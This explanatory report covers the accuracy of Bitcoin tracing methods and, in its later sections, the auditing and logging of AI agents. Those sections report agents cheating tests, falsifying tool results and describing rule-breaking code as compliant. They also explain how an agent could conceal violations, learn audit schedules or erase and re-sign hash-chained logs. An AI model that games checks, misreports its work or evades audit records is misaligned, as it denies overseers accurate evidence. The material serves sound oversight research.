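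Möser and Narayanan tested 26 rules for identifying change outputs, such as looking for round payment amounts or matching address types. Most rules produced few errors but identified only 10% to 30% of change outputs, so the researchers looked for ways to combine them.

The simpler way was a vote, in which one output had to lead the other by a set number of rules. The other was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and can learn when to trust each rule. With both set to mistake about 0.06% of payments for change, the vote found about 39% of the change outputs and the random forest found 82%. The researchers put all of a group's transactions in either the training data or the test data, so that the model couldn't do well just by recognizing an owner it had seen before. They note that this safeguard is imperfect, since one owner can have several groups that nobody has linked.

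The model was somewhat less accurate on transactions from other sources. Its error rate can be measured as how often it rates a randomly chosen payment as more likely to be change than a randomly chosen change output. That rate was about 0.14% on the main test data, 0.4% on 11,196 ransomware payments that other researchers had identified, and 2.4% on 268,774 transactions between known services. The last figure is still good, but it is about 17 times the rate on the main test data.

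When Möser and Narayanan applied the model to about 310 million transactions with unknown change, it identified the change in only half of them, compared with 82% in the test at a slightly less strict setting. The stricter setting may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, so this is another sign that the test set was easier than the rest of the ledger.

### Small error rates and very large groups

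Even at this strict setting, the model's mistakes produced the giant group, which had 223.9 million addresses and contained 113 of the 273 known services. Möser and Narayanan detected the problem by checking their groups against public labels for those services. The restriction they added to keep senders and recipients apart stopped 413,608 merges.

Even with the fix, the number of wrong merges between known services rose with the error rate, from seven at 0.044% to 12 at 0.1% and 60 at 1%. A rule that is correct for 99% of payments would therefore have wrongly merged many of the groups that investigators care about most. For comparison, a simple version of Meiklejohn and colleagues' older change rule, applied without manual corrections, put 177 of the known services in one group.

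Tracing too cautiously also causes errors. Using co-spending alone, Möser and Narayanan estimated that 15 darknet markets had sent 823,839 bitcoins to exchanges. Adding change addresses raised the estimate by 13.8%, to 937,330. An investigator who used only co-spending, the safest rule, would have underestimated the flow, and no false accusation would have revealed the error.

### Peel chains and errors that nobody tagged

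Kappos and colleagues got their ground truth from Chainalysis. The company gave them 241 addresses whose groups it had verified by hand, typically by asking the service concerned, and 20,016 joint transactions, which create false groups. To make the real and false groups similar in size and age, the researchers discarded many, including the 108 largest real ones. This left 60 real groups and 60 false ones, which had between 15 and 3,415 addresses each and were active between 2017 and 2021. The results therefore provide little evidence about the largest exchanges.

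Kappos and colleagues followed peel chains forward from the 60 real groups, using two versions of their own rule and four older change rules. The false discovery rate (one minus precision) is the share of newly added transactions that were wrong. Expansion is the number of added transactions as a percentage of those already in the group.

| Rule | Expansion | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kappos and colleagues, revised version | 124% | 0.02% |
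| Kappos and colleagues, first version | 147% | 0.62% |
| Ermilov and colleagues | 29% | 12.7% |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | 74% | 48.7% |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | 80% | 51.64% |
| Androulaki and colleagues | 93% | 64.19% |

The new rules added more transactions than the old ones and made far fewer known errors. The result for the rule from Meiklejohn and colleagues is surprising because they had estimated in 2013 that a cautious version was wrong only 0.17% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different versions of the rule and different ways of counting errors. But Kappos and colleagues point out that Bitcoin had changed considerably since 2013, and an investigator who applied the old error rate to recent transactions could have been badly misled.

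The 0.02% is probably too low as well. Kappos and colleagues counted an added transaction as wrong only if Chainalysis had tagged it as belonging to a known entity, and they counted untagged transactions as correct. If errors have tags only some of the time, then

$$\text{true false discovery rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate}}{\text{share of errors that have tags}}.$$

The true rate would be 0.2% if a tenth of the errors had tags, and 2% if a hundredth did. The ranking of the six rules is more reliable than the figures, because missing tags affect all of the rules, though not necessarily equally.

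Kappos and colleagues examined some of the mistakes made by the rule's first version, added a condition to prevent them, and tested the revised rule on the same groups. This gave it an advantage over the other rules, so a new set of groups would have been a fairer test.

They also trained a model to tell real groups from false ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on how many of the groups are false. In the test, the model correctly flagged 54 of the 60 false groups and wrongly flagged 7 of the 60 real ones, so 89% of its flags were correct. If only 10 groups in 1,000 were false, the same error rates would produce 9 correct flags and about 116 wrong ones, and only 7% of the flags would be correct. A detector of altered agent logs would lose precision in the same way if experimenters tested it on a set where half the logs were altered and an overseer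 then used it where almost none were.

### The dispute over Bitcoin Fog

These questions about error rates came up in the criminal case against Roman Sterlingov, the alleged operator of Bitcoin Fog. Prosecutors said the service had processed close to $336 million in bitcoin, according to L33tz and Baydakova. A main piece of evidence was a trail from a 2011 withdrawal at Mt. Gox, where Sterlingov had an account in his own name, to a deposit into Bitcoin Fog.

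Jonelle Still of CipherTrace, another tracing company, wrote an expert report for the defense. Bitcoin Magazine's *Chainalysis, The Theranos Of Blockchain Forensics?*, a guest article that strongly favors the defense, summarizes her report. Still mainly criticized Chainalysis's behavioral heuristic, which groups addresses by patterns in the structure or timing of their transactions. She called its use "reckless" and said it included too many addresses. She added that repeatedly grouping addresses by behavior and co-spending would compound the errors.

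CipherTrace calculated a "discrepancy" of roughly 64% for the behavioral rule on Bitcoin Fog. Bitcoin Magazine doesn't explain what this is a percentage of, so it can't be read as an error rate. If CipherTrace compared its own groups with Chainalysis's, the figure would measure disagreement between the two companies, and either could be wrong.

Still objected more broadly that nobody had audited Chainalysis's data or validated its model. Bitcoin Magazine reports that Elizabeth Bisbee, Chainalysis's head of investigations, had acknowledged a lack of scientific evidence for the software's accuracy. Still concluded that tracing should be used only to generate leads and was insufficient as primary evidence.

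She also pointed out that the two most accurate rules from Kappos and colleagues had failed to link the Mt. Gox withdrawal to Bitcoin Fog. That is true of forward tracing, where both rules stopped after one step because the two outputs looked alike, but their backward trace reached the withdrawal after seven steps. The false discovery rates come from forward tracing, which is less prone to error, so the 0.02% doesn't apply to the trail that mattered in court.

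However, anyone can check a co-spending link on the public ledger without trusting Chainalysis. That answers the complaint about secrecy for co-spending, but less so for the behavioral rules, whose exact settings stayed confidential.

Judge Moss applied the *Daubert* standard, which US federal judges use to decide whether a jury may hear expert evidence. Judges consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether experts in the field accept it. No single factor is decisive, so a method without a well-measured error rate can still pass. Moss admitted the tracing evidence as reliable and left the defense free to challenge its accuracy before the jury. In 2024 the jury convicted Sterlingov of money laundering conspiracy and other offenses, and he was sentenced to 12 and a half years in prison.

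A *Daubert* ruling decides whether a jury may hear the evidence, and the one on Chainalysis came the year before *Ghost Clusters* was published. Chainalysis now advertises that it is the only company of its kind "tested under the Daubert standard" in the same sentence as its 95% coverage and 0.01% false positive rate, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking the court had confirmed those numbers.

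On appeal, Sterlingov's lawyers argued that prosecutors hadn't tied him to a crime in Washington, D.C., and had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). The appeals court rejected both arguments and upheld the conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The court found the forensic evidence reliable enough to link him to the service.

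That settles the legal question in this case, but none of these studies measured the accuracy of the Bitcoin Fog grouping. *Ghost Clusters* covered two marketplaces and a different mixer, so the low false positive rate it found is only indirect evidence about Bitcoin Fog. How much accuracy is enough also depends on the use. If 0.5% of the addresses in a group of 20,000 are wrong, 100 addresses belong to somebody else. An investigator choosing which exchange to ask for customer records can tolerate that, because the records will expose most mistakes. But 99.5% accuracy would not protect one of those 100 owners from a wrongful charge if there were no other evidence to check it against.

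## What happens when the people being traced try to defeat the tracing?

Tracing rules depend on how people usually make payments, and people who know the rules can pay differently. The tracer may then miss a real link, so that a thief's money seems to vanish, or infer a false one, which can make a stranger look like the thief. The same evasion can cause either error, depending on whether the tracer notices it.

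### Which assumption each method breaks

In a joint transaction, several owners each supply inputs, so co-spending's assumption that one person controls them all is false. Co-spending then puts all their addresses in one group, and if one owner is a thief, the others appear to control the thief's addresses. A tracer who recognizes the joint transaction can leave it out and avoid the false links, but still won't know which output went to whom.

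A custodial mixer breaks the link between a deposit and a withdrawal by taking a customer's coins and later paying the customer with coins from another source. If the tracer recognizes the mixer, the trail ends there. Otherwise the tracer may follow the deposited coins to an unrelated customer.

Once money moves to another ledger, the tracer can no longer assume that the record is complete. If someone exchanges bitcoin for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, the Bitcoin ledger shows only a payment to the exchange. The exchange's records may link that payment to the ether. Without them, the tracer has to search the Ethereum ledger for a payment of about the same value at about the same time.

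| Evasion | Broken assumption | If the tracer notices | If the tracer doesn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint transaction | One person controls all the inputs | Missed links between inputs and outputs | Strangers end up in one group |
| Custodial mixer | The money coming out is the money that went in | The trail ends at the mixer | The trail leads to another customer |
| Move to another ledger | The ledger shows every payment | The trail ends at the exchange | The exchange's other customers may seem connected |

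There is little evidence on how often tracers notice attempts to defeat the tracing. Möser and Narayanan filtered out joint transactions before grouping addresses and acknowledge that some errors can remain, but they don't estimate how many. Kappos and colleagues come closer to measuring a detection rate, since their model caught 54 of 60 false groups. However, Chainalysis had supplied the joint transactions behind those groups, so the test could include only ones that somebody had already recognized.

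### Which rules fail without warning?

Some joint transactions are easy to recognize because the participants receive equal amounts. Tippe and Deckers (2025), in *Unmixing the mix*, looked for this pattern near their own payments and found none. But in a PayJoin, the payer and the recipient both supply inputs, and the result can look like an ordinary payment. Co-spending then wrongly links the two people, with no sign of an error. The tracer may notice the error later if two large groups of addresses suddenly merge, but would probably miss a false link between two people with a few addresses each.

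Mistakes in change detection also tend to go unnoticed, because a wrong answer looks just like a right one. Tippe and Deckers note that some wallet software may be designed to confuse change detection. Möser and Narayanan's low error rates offer limited reassurance, because people who avoid reusing addresses were less likely to be in their data.

Timing rules assume that payments made close together are more likely to be related. Mixers can defeat these rules by delaying payouts, and the tracer may not notice because a busy ledger nearly always contains some other payment at the expected time.

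A tracing rule is safer if it can stop without choosing an answer. Kappos and colleagues' peel-chain rule stops when it can't distinguish a transaction's two outputs. This misses a link where guessing might have created a false one, and the stopping point shows the investigator where the evidence ran out.

### Two payments through working mixers

To test how much of a trail survives mixing, Tippe and Deckers sent their own money through two mixers. They bought bitcoin on an exchange, sent about 0.004 bitcoin to the first mixer and received it back in one payment. They then sent what remained to the second mixer, which returned it in two payments. Because they knew the true deposits and payouts, they could check what an investigator would have found on the ledger.

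For the first mixer, no chain of transactions connected the deposit to the payout, and the deposit still hadn't moved two months later. But Tippe and Deckers could narrow down the payout by its amount. They searched the 24 hours after the deposit for payments equal to the deposit minus the exact fee and found only two, one of which was their payout.

| What the investigator assumes | Candidates, first mixer | Candidates, second mixer |
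|---|---|---|
| One payout and the exact fee | 2 | 0 |
| One payout and a fee somewhere in the advertised range | 4,453 | 1,422 |
| A payout of any size up to the deposit minus the lowest fee | 461,140 | 391,998 |

Even the best of these results leaves two equally likely candidates, so an investigator who picked one would accuse the wrong person half the time. When 4,453 candidates remain, the search is useful only in combination with other evidence.

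The second mixer's results show how a vague search can hide a wrong assumption. The mixer paid out in two parts, so an investigator who expected one payment was mistaken. The search with the exact fee found nothing, which would have revealed the problem. The search with a range of fees found 1,422 candidates, which were almost certainly all wrong but would not have looked suspicious.

These counts are for a single ledger. Tippe and Deckers didn't test whether they could match a deposit on one ledger to a withdrawal on another. Such matching would probably be harder when the exchange rate is uncertain, because the investigator would have to search a wider range of amounts, just as with an uncertain fee.

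The second mixer did leave a trail, because it reused addresses. About ten days after the deposit, it pooled the money with funds from 94 other addresses and moved it through several more addresses. One of these had already helped fund a payout to Tippe and Deckers, so a search for the shortest path connected their deposit to both payouts.

This connection is weaker than it sounds because the same search could have connected the deposit to many unrelated customers of HTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Two commercial tracing services attributed the shared address to HTX, and the address had received money more than 6,000 times and sent it more than 6,000 times. The connection is mainly useful for showing investigators where to ask for account records, as Tippe and Deckers suggest.

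They also checked for a different kind of false implication using the two services, which score addresses from 0% to 100% by how suspicious they are. At the first mixer, the address that received the legally bought bitcoin scored 10% with both services. The address that received the payout scored 29% with one and 30% with the other, although it belonged to the same innocent customers. At the second mixer, one service gave the deposit address 26% and the other blacklisted it. The services don't explain their methods in detail, so it isn't clear which was closer to the truth.

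The study included only one deposit at each mixer, so it can't provide a success rate for tracing, and the mixers could change their methods at any time. In three US cases against mixer operators, Tippe and Deckers found that investigators had made test payments but identified the operators by other means. The operators of ChipMixer and Bitcoin Fog made mistakes unrelated to how well their services mixed customers' money. The FBI found the internet address of a hidden ChipMixer server, which led to account details, and the operator of Bitcoin Fog had paid for its web hosting with bitcoins that investigators could trace.

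### What BestMixer's customers gave away

Customers pay a custodial mixer to hide the link between their deposit and payout from the public, but the mixer's operator has to know that link. *Mixed Signals* (Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues, 2023) studied BestMixer using data from Dutch police wiretaps on its servers between July 2018 and May 2019. An order contained both the deposit address and the payout addresses, so the wiretaps recorded the link between them.

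Miedema and colleagues confirmed 15,574 of the orders on the Bitcoin ledger. These came from at most 8,838 customers and were worth about $45 million. Many customers had done little to protect themselves in case the mixer's records became available. In 81% of the transactions, the customer gave only one payout address. Of the 14,085 transactions with a known IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), 39% came from connections that police could probably trace to a subscriber. The subscriber may not be the customer, but the name gives investigators a lead.

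The 39% probably overstates how careless the customers were, because it leaves out orders placed through BestMixer's site on Tor, a network that hides users' IP addresses. The wiretap captured full data on Tor orders for only one week, when they made up a share of all orders that was also 39%. If that week was typical, only about a quarter of all orders came from exposed connections.

The careful customers also moved more money. The average Tor order that week was $12,455, compared with $3,857 on the ordinary site, so Tor customers accounted for two thirds of the money. An investigator who could identify everyone with an exposed connection would therefore trace a smaller share of the money than of the orders.

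Repeated use is dangerous for customers because one lapse can undo the care they took in many transactions. A customer who remembers to hide their IP address 95% of the time has about a 64% chance of at least one lapse over 20 transactions. Miedema and colleagues could examine the connections of 1,835 returning customers. Only 48% hid their address every time, and another 174 customers hid it every time except once.

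A lapse exposes a customer's other transactions only if something connects them. BestMixer connected them with a code that customers entered with later orders, so that it wouldn't pay them with coins they had deposited earlier. The code protected customers from people reading the ledger, but anyone reading BestMixer's traffic could use it to group their orders. Of the 408 customers who used the Tor site, 31 had also used the ordinary site with the same code. If one of them had exposed their IP address on the ordinary site, investigators could have linked it to their Tor orders.

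The ledger alone revealed much less. Chainalysis could identify the type of service or other entity behind 11.7% of the transactions paying into BestMixer and 38.8% of those paying out. Those identified payouts made up 62.6% of the money. Knowing that money went to an exchange doesn't show which deposit it came from, so these percentages don't measure how often deposits could be linked to payouts.

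Miedema and colleagues studied one mixer, and they note that customers may have become more careful since police shut it down. Their checks may also have removed some of the least careful customers, because the checks excluded 3,661 orders in which a payout address received more than one payment within four days. This could happen if a customer reused an address.

### When more auditing leads to better hiding

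If people respond to tracing by hiding more, past success rates can't show how well it will work in future. Miedema and colleagues cite Chainalysis data in which the average amount flowing into mixers reached a record in 2022, after police had closed BestMixer and the US had charged the alleged operators of two others. This is consistent with criminals hiding more in response to enforcement, but it could also reflect growth in cryptocurrency use.

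AI agents have also altered records of their own actions, both in tests and in practice. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to study how such agents might respond to random audits. In the model, an agent chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one, and if it takes the unauthorized one, how much effort to spend hiding it. Its developer commits in advance to choosing evaluators at random and sets the penalty for getting caught. The agent knows the odds and picks whatever gives it the highest expected score.

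More auditing then makes violations less attractive, so some agents stop. It also gives those that continue more reason to conceal their violations, because they are more likely to be audited and have more to gain from getting through an audit undetected.

An example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the penalty is 100 points and an audit discovers an unconcealed violation 90% of the time. An agent can spend 10 points on concealment to lower the chance of discovery to 20%.

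| Share of runs audited | Expected cost of an open violation | Expected cost of a hidden violation | Cheaper choice | Chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 12 | Open | 9% |
| 30% | 27 | 16 | Hidden | 6% |

Tripling the audits makes a violator less likely to get caught. Suppose that 50 agents would gain 12 points from a violation and another 50 would gain 30. At the lower audit rate, all 100 violate the rules and the developer catches about 9. At the higher rate, the first 50 stop, and the developer catches about 3 of the other 50. The higher rate halves the number of violations, but a developer who assumed that audits still exposed 90% of the violations they examined would conclude from the 3 catches that only about 11 had occurred, when there were 50.

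Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing raises concealment among agents that keep violating the rules. The catch rate may fall as a result, but it doesn't have to. If concealment in the example had taken 25 points from an agent, agents would still have preferred open violations at the higher audit rate, and the developer would have caught more of them. Concealment can also increase the harm each remaining violation does to other people.

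### The evidence has to survive

The model does allow rare audits to deter every agent, under three conditions. Evidence of the violation must survive concealment, the agent must be unable to learn beforehand whether it faces an audit, and the developer must be able to raise the penalty as far as necessary. For a given method of concealment, the audit rate needed is

$$\frac{\text{gain from the violation} - \text{cost of concealment}}{\text{chance that an audit still finds it} \times \text{penalty}}.$$

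The developer has to audit at the highest such rate across all the agents and methods. In the example, deterring an agent that gains 30 points and hides its violation requires an audit rate of (30 − 10) / (0.2 × 100), or 100%. A penalty of 1,000 points lowers the rate to 10%, and one of 10,000 lowers it to 1%. A developer can set such penalties in training, whereas a court can't collect a fine larger than a person's wealth.

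But if concealment erases the evidence completely, the chance of discovery is zero, so no penalty or audit rate can deter the agent. It loses 10 points by concealing the violation and gains 30 from committing it. The developer then has to make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains from a violation, for example by giving it credit for stopping.

A different problem arises if the agent can find out in advance whether it will be audited. Suppose it can give up 5 points to find out, and breaks the rules only if it won't be audited. This strategy benefits the agent unless the developer audits at least 83% of runs. A bigger penalty doesn't help, because the agent never breaks the rules in a run that will be audited. Gans and Holden conclude that a policy of rare audits with severe penalties is especially vulnerable to agents that can learn the schedule.

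Gans and Holden apply the model to OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The test gave credit only for a correct flag, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification. On an impossible task, an agent that stopped honestly would score nothing anyway, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. They think the evidence condition held for the main violation, because the evidence withstood the agents' observed attempts to alter it. They blame the violation on the limited penalty and on the grader, which was worth investigating because OpenAI had fixed it in advance. Their judgment about the evidence is less certain than the rest, since a fully successful alteration wouldn't be among the observed attempts.

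The model predicts what agents would do under its assumptions but, as Nordqvist (2026) rightly stresses in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, it doesn't measure how deployed agents behave. Two of the assumptions look doubtful for current agents. The first is that the agent knows the true odds of an audit, whereas many of OpenAI's agents were trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. The second is that a penalty written into an agent's objective changes which action it prefers, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that it may not.

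*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents wrote code that had to follow a specification and pass tests. Some cheated by passing the tests without following the specification. Warning the agents that their work would be reviewed deterred only one of the models registered for the study, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in every model. A theory of deterrence based on penalties wouldn't predict that stating the rule would work better than threatening a review, as it did in this setting.

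The agents in the experiment couldn't alter their logs, but they still hid what they had done. They described rule-breaking code as compliant in 22% of reports and disguised a special case as a general rule in 33% of solutions. Protecting a log from alteration therefore preserves the evidence but doesn't ensure that a reviewer will understand it.

Reviewers also have limited time. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect a firm's violations, and finds that partial investment in monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. If people must review every flagged case, false alarms matter as much as the detection rate. For example, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 innocent runs produces 1,000 false alarms. If reviewers can examine only 200 cases, they may never see most of the real violations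 it flags.

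## Which records make reconstruction possible, and what do they cost?

Auditing can deter an agent only if evidence of a violation survives. Before the agent starts, developers decide what to record, where to keep it and for how long, and those decisions mostly determine whether the evidence survives. Each choice closes different gaps in the record, and none closes them all.

### Recording an action before it runs

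If a program logs an action only after finishing it, a crash in between leaves an action with no entry. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a design from Meta that reverses the order. It splits an agent into parts that pass work to one another through a shared log:

1. The driver asks the language model what to do next and writes the proposed action to the log as an "intention".
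2. One or more voters read the intention and add votes for or against it.
3. A decider counts the votes and adds a "commit" or an "abort".
4. The executor carries out committed actions only, and adds the result.

If the log ends with a commit and no result, the overseer knows which action was in progress when something went wrong. In one test, Balakrishnan and colleagues stopped an agent that was taking too long to calculate checksums (short codes that reveal changes to files) for 2,000 folders. A second agent read the first one's intentions from the log, found from the output file that 1,184 folders were done, and finished the other 816. It needed the output file because the log contained the script but not its progress. Logging before execution produces one entry per request to the executor, and a single request can be a script with thousands of operations.

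Oathpost is a service that decides whether each tool call may go ahead and must save its decision before answering. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested whether this write-first rule holds when parts of the system fail. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off the service and the components it depends on, in 13 ways. Every decision that a client received was in the record exactly once. For comparison, Shaw then set the database to confirm each save before the data reached the disk. Crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one loss in each of five runs.

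An entry written before an action doesn't show that the action happened. Oathpost recorded decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A client set to refuse unanswered calls would not have run any of these actions. To know which permitted actions ran, the overseer needs a second entry written after the action.

The operator also has to choose what happens when the recorder is down. Oathpost can refuse the call, or let it run and save a marker on the client's machine. The default is to let the call run, which keeps the agent working, and the marker at least shows where the log has a gap.

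### Recorders at different layers

Logging an action before it runs helps only if the action passes through the logging system. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that checks in the agent's framework may miss execution paths that lower layers cover. For example, if an agent runs a script that starts a background program, and that program uploads a file an hour later, the framework records only the script. The other recorders might catch the upload, but each has its own weakness.

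| Recorder | What it records best | Common reason for gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Requests, arguments and context | Scripts do things the framework doesn't see |
| Operating system | Processes, files and connections | Events arrive faster than the recorder can save them |
| Network | Destinations and times | Encryption hides contents, or traffic takes another route |
| Receiving service | What the service accepted or changed | Another company holds the log |

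Because these weaknesses differ, the recorders are less likely to miss the same action. In Theodoro's experiment, for example, the end-state record showed actions that both telemetry logs had lost. Four recorders that all send their entries through the same relay would lose much of this benefit.

Operating-system recorders cover every program on the machine, but they usually hold events in memory until another program saves them. If that program falls behind, older events can disappear. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a study of tracing on Android phones, notes that this happens silently, and that losing a single connection event can break the link between a suspicious download and where its contents went.

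In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich measured these losses on Linux using programs that produce a known number of events. They compared existing tools with their own, also called eAudit.

| Tool | Test | Events lost |
|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | Simulated mail server, one core | About 66% |
| ProvBPF | Simulated mail server, one core | About 98% |
| Tetragon and Tracee | Simulated mail server, 12-core machine | About 90% |
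| Sysdig | Worst result across seven programs | Over 95% |
| Auditd | Simulated mail server, one core | None, but the program ran about 8 times slower |
| eAudit | All seven programs, up to 12 cores | None |

Most of these programs were deliberately demanding. Compiling the Linux kernel is closer to what a coding agent does. During that test, Sysdig lost almost no records, but Tetragon and Tracee still lost a significant share. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably cause much smaller losses. However, Sekar and colleagues warn that attackers can time their actions for busy periods or create the load themselves. The average loss rate would then understate how many harmful actions are missing.

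Larger buffers don't solve the problem. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) tested three recorders with the largest buffers they could use, at 1.6 million events per second on each core. Sysdig lost 88% of the events, LTTng 52%, and Linux Audit, the system auditd belongs to, 99%. Linux Audit lost nothing in the other study, so overseers should measure losses under their own workload and settings.

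### A hash chain with three entries

Cryptography can reveal changes made to a log entry after it was recorded. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, and changing the text almost always changes the number. A hash chain calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash.

In a toy version of this, each entry has a number, and its hash is the last two digits of 7 times the previous hash plus that number. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

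| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read customers.csv | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Upload customers.csv | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3. Write summary.txt | 31 | 7 × 29 + 31 = 234 | 34 |

To check the log, an overseer repeats the calculations and compares the results with the stored hashes. Suppose somebody wants to hide the upload.

| What they do | What the check finds | Does it reveal the change? |
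|---|---|---|
| Replace entry 2 with "Read prices.csv" (20) | Entry 2 gives 04, but the stored hash is 29 | Yes |
| Delete entry 2 | Entry 3 now gives 15, but the stored hash is 34 | Yes |
| Delete entries 2 and 3 | Entry 1 still gives 12 | Only if someone else kept a later hash |
| Replace entry 2 and recalculate all later hashes | The new hashes, 04 and 59, are consistent | Only if someone else kept 29 or 34 |
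| Keep the upload out of the log from the start | Entries 1 and 3 give 12 and 15, as stored | No |

With the toy function, anyone could find a different entry with the same hash in a minute, but this is impractical with the functions real systems use, such as SHA-256.

Digital signatures prevent some forgeries. The logging system signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone without the private key can't replace an entry and produce a valid chain, but they can still delete entries from the end, because the signatures on the remaining entries stay valid. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed chain in which checks caught every kind of edit and forgery tried, but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

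The usual remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash where the log's owner can't change it. In Tallam's test, this revealed every deletion. *Mandato* (2026), for example, periodically anchors its log with timestamps from outside the system. The copy doesn't protect entries added after it was made. In Shaw's exports, up to several hundred recent entries at a time had no signed checkpoint yet.

None of this helps if the upload never enters the log, because the outside copy of the final hash would also be 15 and would match the incomplete log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its records on a blockchain, but its guarantee covers only recorded events. In a passage Shaw quotes, it does not guarantee "that all events reach the recorder".

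### Logs that the agent can't reach

Cryptography does little to protect a log if the agent controls both the log and the signing key. An agent that keeps a signed hash chain in a folder it can edit, with the private key in the same folder, could upload a customer file, delete the entry recording the upload, recalculate the hashes and sign them again. The altered log would still pass every check.

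If the agent always deletes the log entry for a forbidden upload, the lack of an entry doesn't make it any less likely that one happened.

Without the key, the agent can't forge signatures, but it could still delete the file. A log on another machine that allows new entries but no changes gives much stronger evidence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses such a log and also keeps the keys and the rules off the machine that runs the agent.

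Log entries are vulnerable until they leave the agent's machine. Sekar and colleagues found that existing recorders held tens or hundreds of thousands of events in memory, sometimes about a second's worth of activity. An attacker who gained full control of the machine could erase these events before they were saved. Their own recorder, eAudit, typically reduced the number of events at risk to hundreds, and to a handful for the most important events.

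LogAct also limits what each part of the agent may write to the log. The executor runs code from the model, so it is the part an attacker is most likely to take over. It can't add votes or commits, so it can't approve its own actions. But it does write the results, and Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that an executor that had modified itself could misreport everything it did afterwards. The log would still accurately show what the agent had permission to do. The falsified tool results that METR found in OpenAI's transcripts show the same weakness. The best check on a reported result is a record from the service that received the action, provided the agent can't write to that record either.

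In the published LogAct experiments, the voters and decider ran as separate processes from the executor, but the driver ran alongside it, so the experiments didn't use the strongest separation.

### Following work from one agent to another

Even good logs from several layers are hard to combine without shared identifiers, such as Mishra and Sharad's delegation identifier or the labels in Yun and colleagues' table. An investigator may also need to know on whose behalf the agent acted. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe a chain from a human user to the organization running the agent, then to the main agent, its subagents and finally the tool. They argue that investigators should be able to trace every consequential action back to a person.

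Reconstruction is harder when the agents belong to different organizations and no central system coordinates them. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol for this case in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. The sender signs each message, which includes a task identifier, a step number, the sender and receiver, the work done in that step, the work remaining and the hash of the previous message. An auditor with the complete set of messages can check who passed what to whom, and in what order.

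An auditor can't always attribute a violation to a single agent. If a message arrives with an invalid signature, the auditor can't tell whether the sender sent it that way or the receiver altered it, so it names both as possible culprits.

Laws and colleagues report that the auditor identified the responsible agent in 98% of attacks. For attacks that followed the protocol's rules, it relied on a language model instructed to assume an attack by a single agent. The 98% therefore doesn't measure how often the auditor would accuse an agent when no attack had occurred. The protocol also assumes that malicious agents don't work together. Because the messages contain each agent's own account of its work, an agent could make an extra tool call and leave no sign of it in the trace by not mentioning it.

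### What the measurements show about cost

Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, a gateway they built. It intercepts each tool call, checks it against a set of rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also adds a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model usually takes at least a second to respond, so the gateway adds less than 1% to the duration of most steps.

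Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.6%. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test. Even if these had been a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a gateway that misses up to 7%. The attacks were a curated set, so the miss rate against attackers who had studied the rules could be much higher. The tests didn't measure what share of an agent's actions Aegis recorded, which matters more for reconstruction.

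Balakrishnan and colleagues tested LogAct on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Yun and colleagues also used. LogAct ran with a 2024 model that was easy to trick.

| Setup | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voters | 81.4% | 48.2% | 6.7 seconds |
| Rule-based voter | 49.5% | 1.4% | 10.6 seconds |
| Rule-based voter, with a model that can overrule it | 78.4% | 1.4% | 12.2 seconds |

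The final setup did three percentage points less useful work, took 82% longer and used 13% more tokens. Most of this overhead comes from deciding whether to block actions. An overseer who only wants a record could let every action through without a vote, and in a simple programming task, running the model took up most of the time rather than logging. The security result looks better than it should, because the researchers had a language model write the rules after showing it how the tested model behaved.

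Saving each decision safely also takes time. In Shaw's tests, writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the system wasn't busy. One customer's log could typically handle 58.5 decisions per second, but only 19.4 in the worst of five repetitions. The typical rate is enough for about 585 agents if each makes one call every ten seconds. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so a data center could be faster, but it would still have to write the entries in a single chain one at a time.

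### Storage and retention

Sekar and colleagues estimate that existing operating-system recorders can produce over 400 gigabytes a day on one machine, or more than 70 terabytes in six months. eAudit's files are about a tenth the size of other tools' files. LogAct's log grew by about 2.6 kilobytes per second in the programming task, which would add up to about 40 gigabytes over six months of continuous work. A reasonable compromise is to keep every tool call for a long time, and to keep detailed operating-system events for a shorter time or keep only the most important types.

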